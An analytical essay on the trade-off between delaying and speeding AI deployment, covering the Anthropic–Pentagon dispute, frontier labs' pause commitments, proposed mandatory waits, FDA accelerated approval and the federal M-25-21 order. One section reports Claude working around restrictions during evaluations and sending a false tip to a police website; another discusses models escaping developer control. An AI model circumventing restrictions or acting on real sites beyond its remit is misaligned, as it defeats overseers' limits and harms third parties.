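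The government penalized Anthropic for withholding permission, not for being slow, but this could affect other suppliers in much the same way as a delay penalty. Losing the 2025 agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. A supplier that doubts its model is ready for some military use might accept the first loss but not the second. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. The court rulings don't show whether those vendors had tested their models for these uses and found them safe, or had just kept quiet.

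The dispute also shows how much harder it is to stop using an AI system than not to start. The Treasury stopped offering Claude to its staff within a week. The Pentagon, which considered Anthropic a threat to national security, gave itself six months to remove Claude. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its challenge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But if Claude had become part of important military work, removing it overnight might have been more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

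By the end, the government's case in California rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before they approve it, so this fear is a reason to test for longer. Longer testing conflicts with Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

### Promises to pause and the behaviour of rivals

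AI developers have weakened their own promises to pause for reasons other than government pressure. Anthropic changed its policy on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, but gave competition as its reason. The policy covers catastrophic risks from developing and releasing AI, while the Pentagon dispute was about two contract clauses.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February version ended the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set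 the pace".

Anthropic didn't abandon delay altogether. Time magazine reported that, under the new policy, the company promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

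Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

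The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals instructions for making a weapon, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little risk. But if two models each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping their developer's control, adding the second raises the chance of at least one escape from 5 percent to almost 10 percent, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax safeguards against escape.

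Google DeepMind's wording was looser than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, the company said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition could apply even if no rival had released anything dangerous. The current *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, relies on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk.

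All three companies have therefore wanted some freedom to respond to competitors. They differ in what would trigger a change and how easily outsiders could check it. OpenAI promises to announce an adjustment, and its trigger is a release everyone can see. Anthropic's reported promise to delay depends on its leaders' opinion of who is ahead, and in a close race each company can sincerely believe another is ahead.

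Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The criticism has force because a promise to pause is useful mainly when it is hard to keep. If the promise lapses whenever rivals are moving fast, it probably won't apply when the company most wants to hurry. But Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals are less careful and would carry on regardless. A company that stopped would then lose customers and influence while barely reducing the danger. The race models in the previous chapter differed on whether rivals would carry on, and these policies don't resolve the question.

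In this case the delay penalty comes from the market. A company that pauses can lose customers to a competitor's model the same day, even if no regulator fines it. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

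### Pauses that AI companies have made

Companies still pause some of their work. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

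In one of the incidents, Fortune reported, a Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

This is a good example of stopping before anyone has proved serious harm. Anthropic suspended a whole category of activity, though the known damage was small. But it's weak evidence about pauses that require more sacrifice, because no customer lost a service. Anthropic could still test its models on simulated websites, although a model may behave differently there than on the real internet. The company itself bore most of the burden, in the form of less realistic tests, which would not show up in its sales or number of users.

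A company can also withdraw its main products if a government leaves it little choice. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Anthropic shut down its Mythos and Fable models altogether in 2026 to comply with an order that banned foreign nationals from using them. It has since released newer versions of both. Customers' dependence on the models evidently didn't make a shutdown impossible. But this pause followed a government order, so it doesn't show what the company would have done about a fault of its own.

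### Proposals for a shared wait

If competition makes it too hard for one company to pause alone, a rule that slows all of them might help. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask for an immediate halt. A country that agreed to slow down would want a way to check that others were slowing down too.

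Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for the leading American developers in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. As of early December, no law required such a wait.

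The wait would reverse the burden of proof for two or three months. Employees who wanted more time for testing would not have to show that the model was dangerous. Nor would they have to explain to investors why a competitor was ahead, because the competitor would have to wait too. The rule would take little away from current users, since it restricts how the company uses the model for its own research. On day 91, however, anyone who still had doubts would need to persuade the company or the government to act on them.

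In Gan's scenario, the company needs to halve the danger almost six times, and the 90-day wait would be long enough to halve it about once. The company might achieve less, because the wait as described doesn't require it to spend the time on safety research. If the scenario is roughly right, the wait would be more useful for finding faults in a new model than for solving the underlying problems.

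David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture" (regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control), Axios reported. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover. Large companies can afford outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and a company that has promised not to pause alone has an interest in making its rivals pause too. But that interest doesn't make the plan harmful. If the companies really are stuck in a race that none of them wants, a common rule would benefit both them and the public.

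Whether the wait would protect the leaders depends on what a new model has to be "much stronger" than. If the comparison is with the best model that any company already has, the leading company has to wait, and smaller rivals get 60 to 90 days to catch up. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, a small developer making a big leap would have to wait even though the leaders had passed that level long ago. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against the second version. Neither version would bind a Chinese developer, so an American company that feared losing to China would still have a reason to oppose the wait unless the tools requested in July made a wider agreement possible.

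## Rules that count delay and keep a margin

A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days gives every new model the same extra time, whether its testers need a week or a year. Other rules are meant to count the harm of waiting while keeping the tests, and several have been in use long enough to show how organisations respond to them.

### Rewarding results or use

A regulator that thinks banks are too slow to fight fraud can order them to adopt AI or make them pay for the fraud they miss. Britain has taken the second approach since October 2024, requiring banks to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's banks normally split the cost, which a bank can reduce by using AI or by calling customers before large transfers.

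Repayment changes the benefit *B* in the threshold formula instead of adding a penalty *D*. A bank that receives stolen money and bears none of the loss gains nothing from detecting the theft, so its threshold for deploying a new detection system is zero. If it bears half the loss and all the harm from a faulty system, its threshold rises to about 2.6 percent, the same as the overcautious hospital committee's. That is still too low, but the regulator has raised it without having to judge any AI system.

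The British record is short and mixed. The trade body UK Finance counted a fifth fewer of these frauds in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule covered only the last three months of 2024. In the first half of 2025, the amount stolen was 12 percent higher than a year earlier.

Organisations can game both kinds of duty. A bank can satisfy a duty to adopt AI by installing a system and ignoring its alerts. A count of uses can rise without anyone using more AI. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's reported uses went from 18 to 425 in a year, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects.

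A duty to detect more fraud is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but a bank can meet it by stopping more honest payments. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the bank's old system catches 600 of them while wrongly stopping 5,000 honest payments. A better system would catch 800 without stopping more honest payments. The bank could also catch 800 by lowering the old system's threshold for stopping a payment, but it would then stop 40,000 honest ones. A regulator who counts only the frauds caught would rate both choices equally. FinCEN's proposal to give banks credit for "demonstrable outputs" has the same weakness unless the outputs include honest customers turned away.

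Duties based on results also require that someone can observe the results. Victims of payment fraud complain, so a regulator can learn roughly how much a bank missed. Hardly anyone complains about undetected money laundering, and a bank that reports more laundering may have more criminal customers rather than better detection. A supervisor could measure detection better by planting fake suspicious transactions, much as American hospitals test their software with fake prescriptions.

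### Early release with later proof

Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on a *surrogate endpoint*, an indirect sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval. Patients who can't wait get the drug years sooner, and part of the safety margin comes after release instead of before it.

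Confirmatory trials have often been late. HCPLive describes a study of 177 such trials for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021. Of the 100 trials finished or due by September 2021, 54 were late. For non-cancer drugs, 93 percent were late, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

Companies had a financial reason to delay finishing their trials. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of failing its trial. Because the drug usually stays on the market while the trial is unfinished, each year of delay is worth $60 million to the company on average, ignoring anything it would gain from full approval. Federal inspectors estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials, MedCity News reports.

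Even finished trials didn't always show whether a drug helped patients. Undark's *Will New FDA Rules Help Dial Back Expedited Drugs?* (2023) describes an analysis of 93 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, in which only 20 percent of follow-up studies showed that patients lived longer. Some of the others just measured the same surrogate endpoint again. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn only 5 percent of the approvals.

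Removing a drug could take years even after it clearly failed a later trial. A follow-up study of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, found no benefit to mothers or babies. The manufacturer refused to withdraw it, and the FDA had been trying to remove it for more than two years when Fortune (2022) described the dispute. It left the market in 2023. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the confirmatory trial of one myeloma drug found "worse overall survival". The trial revealed a danger that the early evidence had missed, but patients had already been taking the drug.

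In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to require companies to start a confirmatory trial before a drug receives accelerated approval, and made it easier to withdraw that approval. Before then, the agency "couldn't say no" to a drug that met all the criteria but whose trial wasn't under way, an FDA official said at a conference covered by RAPS. Of 11 new drugs and biological medicines that received accelerated approval in 2023, 10 had a confirmatory trial at least under way, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

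Starting confirmatory trials early probably helps. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that cancer drugs with a trial under way at approval gained full approval significantly faster. But the researchers also found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest, so differences between the drugs may explain some of the gap. The reform also did not improve the early evidence. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA’s accelerated drug approval process* reports that Congress did not adopt proposals to require trials that measure outcomes patients care about.

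An authority that allows early use of an AI system could apply the same lesson by requiring that the later test already be running and that permission lapse on a set date unless the results have arrived. FDLI's *The Accelerated Approval Program* argues against such a lapse for drugs. Withdrawing a drug only because its trial is late denies patients a treatment that may work, and missing evidence doesn't prove that it fails. That argument is strong when a dying patient has no other treatment, but much weaker when a bank's old fraud system still works or a hospital's radiologists can go back to reading every scan.

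### An order to hurry and to test

The American government has applied a stop date to its own AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to "lean forward" on adoption and remove unnecessary requirements. The order, which officials usually call M-25-21, came from Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It doesn't cover national security systems.

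The same order requires seven safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The assessment must document the potential effects "of using or not using AI". A reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment before an official signs to accept the risk.

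Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or "safely discontinue" the use. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because agencies must stop using a system unless somebody shows that it complies. The year's notice gave agencies time to prepare a fallback.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB also told agencies, in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. The Pentagon's waiver board has no such published limits.

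M-25-21 still appears to be in effect. Officials were applying it in August and October 2026, and there was no clear sign of a replacement by early December.

### What happened at the deadline

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses of AI in federal agencies' 2025 inventories. More than 85 percent of those fully deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have tested some systems without recording the tests, so this figure measures missing paperwork better than missing tests.

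The deadline led some agencies to stop some uses of AI. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) completed the entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and several other departments had not published updates when FedScoop checked.

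FedScoop found very few waivers. In one, the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department didn't class the tool as high-impact. But agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, even though OMB presumes they are. Many said the AI was not a "principal basis" for any decision.

Some of those decisions must be right. But an agency that reclassifies a system avoids all seven safeguards, while one that asks for a waiver has to justify skipping each of them and renew the request every year. An agency in a hurry would reclassify. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses in April.

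Homeland Security used a different provision of M-25-21, which exempts pilots from the safeguards if they are limited in size and length and meet certain other conditions. In July, nearly four months after the deadline, the department listed a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. The department also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). In the same update, it retired a system, in use since 2019, that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. The department gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the stop rule led to the retirement.

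The exemptions may be getting broader. In August, the government's personnel office argued that failing to adopt AI may be harming federal hiring, and advised agencies that most uses in hiring aren't high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that this includes AI used to evaluate applicants, as long as an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning. Following that condition properly takes a lot of work. Suppose an AI system ranks 500 applicants and an official reads only the top 20 files. The AI has in effect rejected the other 480 without anyone reviewing them. If the official reads all 500, the AI saves much less time.

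*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's latest directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer can't formally override M-25-21. But critics point out that the directive requires no expiry date, notice to Congress or independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices.

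### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The VA's inspector general, who audits the department independently, gives the clearest account of how the two halves of M-25-21 worked together. VA staff could use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot, for work involving patient information. The VA didn't class either tool as high-impact, so it didn't apply the required safeguards.

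VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) also found limited coordination with the department's patient-safety programmes. VA leaders had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and their wish to reduce barriers to innovation "influenced oversight decisions", according to FedScoop. One leader read M-25-21 as an instruction to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", U.S. Medicine reports. The order similarly tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk.

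This is unusually direct evidence that an order to adopt faster narrowed a safety margin, because independent auditors asked the people who made the decisions. The inspectors reported a potential risk, and the evidence doesn't show that patients were harmed. However, MeriTalk notes that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify or track the risks of generative AI, so harm could have gone unrecorded.

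CDO Magazine reports that the VA had stronger oversight of its pilot of another AI tool, which drafts clinical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. The department evidently could supervise such tools when it recognised the risk. The weak point was the decision about which tools counted as high-impact, and the people who made it also wanted the tools in use.

### Trials under supervision

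Other regulators let companies try AI under supervision before a full release. Three of the best-known schemes work at different stages:

| Scheme | What companies do |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong's generative AI sandbox | Banks build and test tools with shared computing power and comments from the HKMA |
| Live testing at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | Firms use AI in real markets, with support from the regulator |
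| AI Airlock at Britain's medicines regulator | Makers of medical AI work through unsolved safety questions with regulators and health experts |

Hong Kong's scheme has grown fastest. Ten banks brought 15 projects to the first round in 2024, and 20 banks brought 27 to the second in 2025. Banks in the second round focused more on using AI to check other AI. That may catch many errors, though two similar models can miss the same ones.

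The medicines regulator chose the Airlock's first products partly for the problems they posed. One company worked on how hospitals could notice an AI tool's performance slipping after installation, a fault that no test before release would find. Solving these problems can help the regulator write better rules for every manufacturer, including those that didn't take part. But a product that completes the Airlock still has to go through the normal approval process.

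Live testing can reveal things that laboratory testing can't, such as how customers respond to bad advice. Like any limited release, it works best when the damage is limited to the customers who take part. The British scheme began only in late 2025, and the firms in it volunteered, so their experience may be a poor guide to how careless firms would behave.

None of these schemes is known for holding a product back. That could mean participants fixed their products' faults, weak products never entered, or companies quietly dropped weak ones. Regulators could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing how many projects companies changed or abandoned, and why. The schemes look like a sensible way to shorten delays, but without those figures outsiders can't tell how well they protect a safety margin.

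### Advice from the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which was open for comment until 22 July, describes 12 good practices for any institution that adopts AI. The first four ask boards to set a strategy and decide how much risk to accept, make named people responsible, maintain a system for managing AI risk, and keep staff skills up to date.

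The next six practices apply to each use of AI. An institution should judge how important and risky the use is, choose a suitable model, control the quality of its data, and prefer a model it can explain, or compensate with other controls if it can't. It should also test and monitor performance, and match human oversight to the risk. The last two practices deal with cyberattacks and outside suppliers.

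The FSB adds that institutions "may also need to consider the implications of not adopting AI", and gives fraud as an example. This is much milder than the Indian committee's warning about inertia. The FSB doesn't tell institutions what to conclude, and it says it doesn't intend to influence decisions about adopting any particular technology.

That balance is sound, but the practices are voluntary and the FSB presents them as options, so a bank in a hurry could choose only the ones it already follows. They will probably matter most if national supervisors ask about them during inspections, since a bank would then have to explain why it had left one out.

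### Who employs the tester

All these designs depend on somebody who can report a bad result without suffering for it. Accelerated approval relied on trials run by companies that stood to lose sales if the results were poor. Under M-25-21, the reviewer works for the same agency as the people who want the system. The chief AI officer can waive the safeguards but is also supposed to promote adoption, and a White House fact sheet calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". Because of that role, their waivers are weak evidence that a safeguard was unnecessary.

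Inspectors general can contradict an agency's own account, and their budgets and careers don't depend on how many staff use AI. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in its inventory. Its inspector general later said the agency needed better ways to classify them, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

One objection is that independent bodies are too slow, as the FDA was during the drug lag. A tester who is blamed for every failure but gets no credit for any benefit will always want another test. Freeing testers from pressure to adopt a technology therefore removes a bias toward approval but can introduce a bias toward delay.

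Regulators could have testers estimate the chance of failure and leave the deployment decision to an official who is accountable for harm from delay as well as harm from failure. The testers would then have less reason to delay, because they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates. Regulators could set a deadline for the testers' report without setting one for approval. That deadline would still need to allow enough time for testing, since deadlines for drug reviewers seem to have caused some harm.

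Testers can also report in stages. The VA's inspector general issued a preliminary warning in its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, five months before the full audit. Money can also shorten the queue, as drug-review fees did. A company pays the FDA's application fee whether or not its drug is approved, so the agency doesn't lose the fee by rejecting the drug.

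More staff won't solve the problem if the system changes faster than anyone can test it. If a proper test takes four months and the supplier replaces the model every three, the results will always describe a model that is no longer in use. The organisation then has to keep the tested version for longer, or rely mainly on checks during use and on being able to switch the system off.
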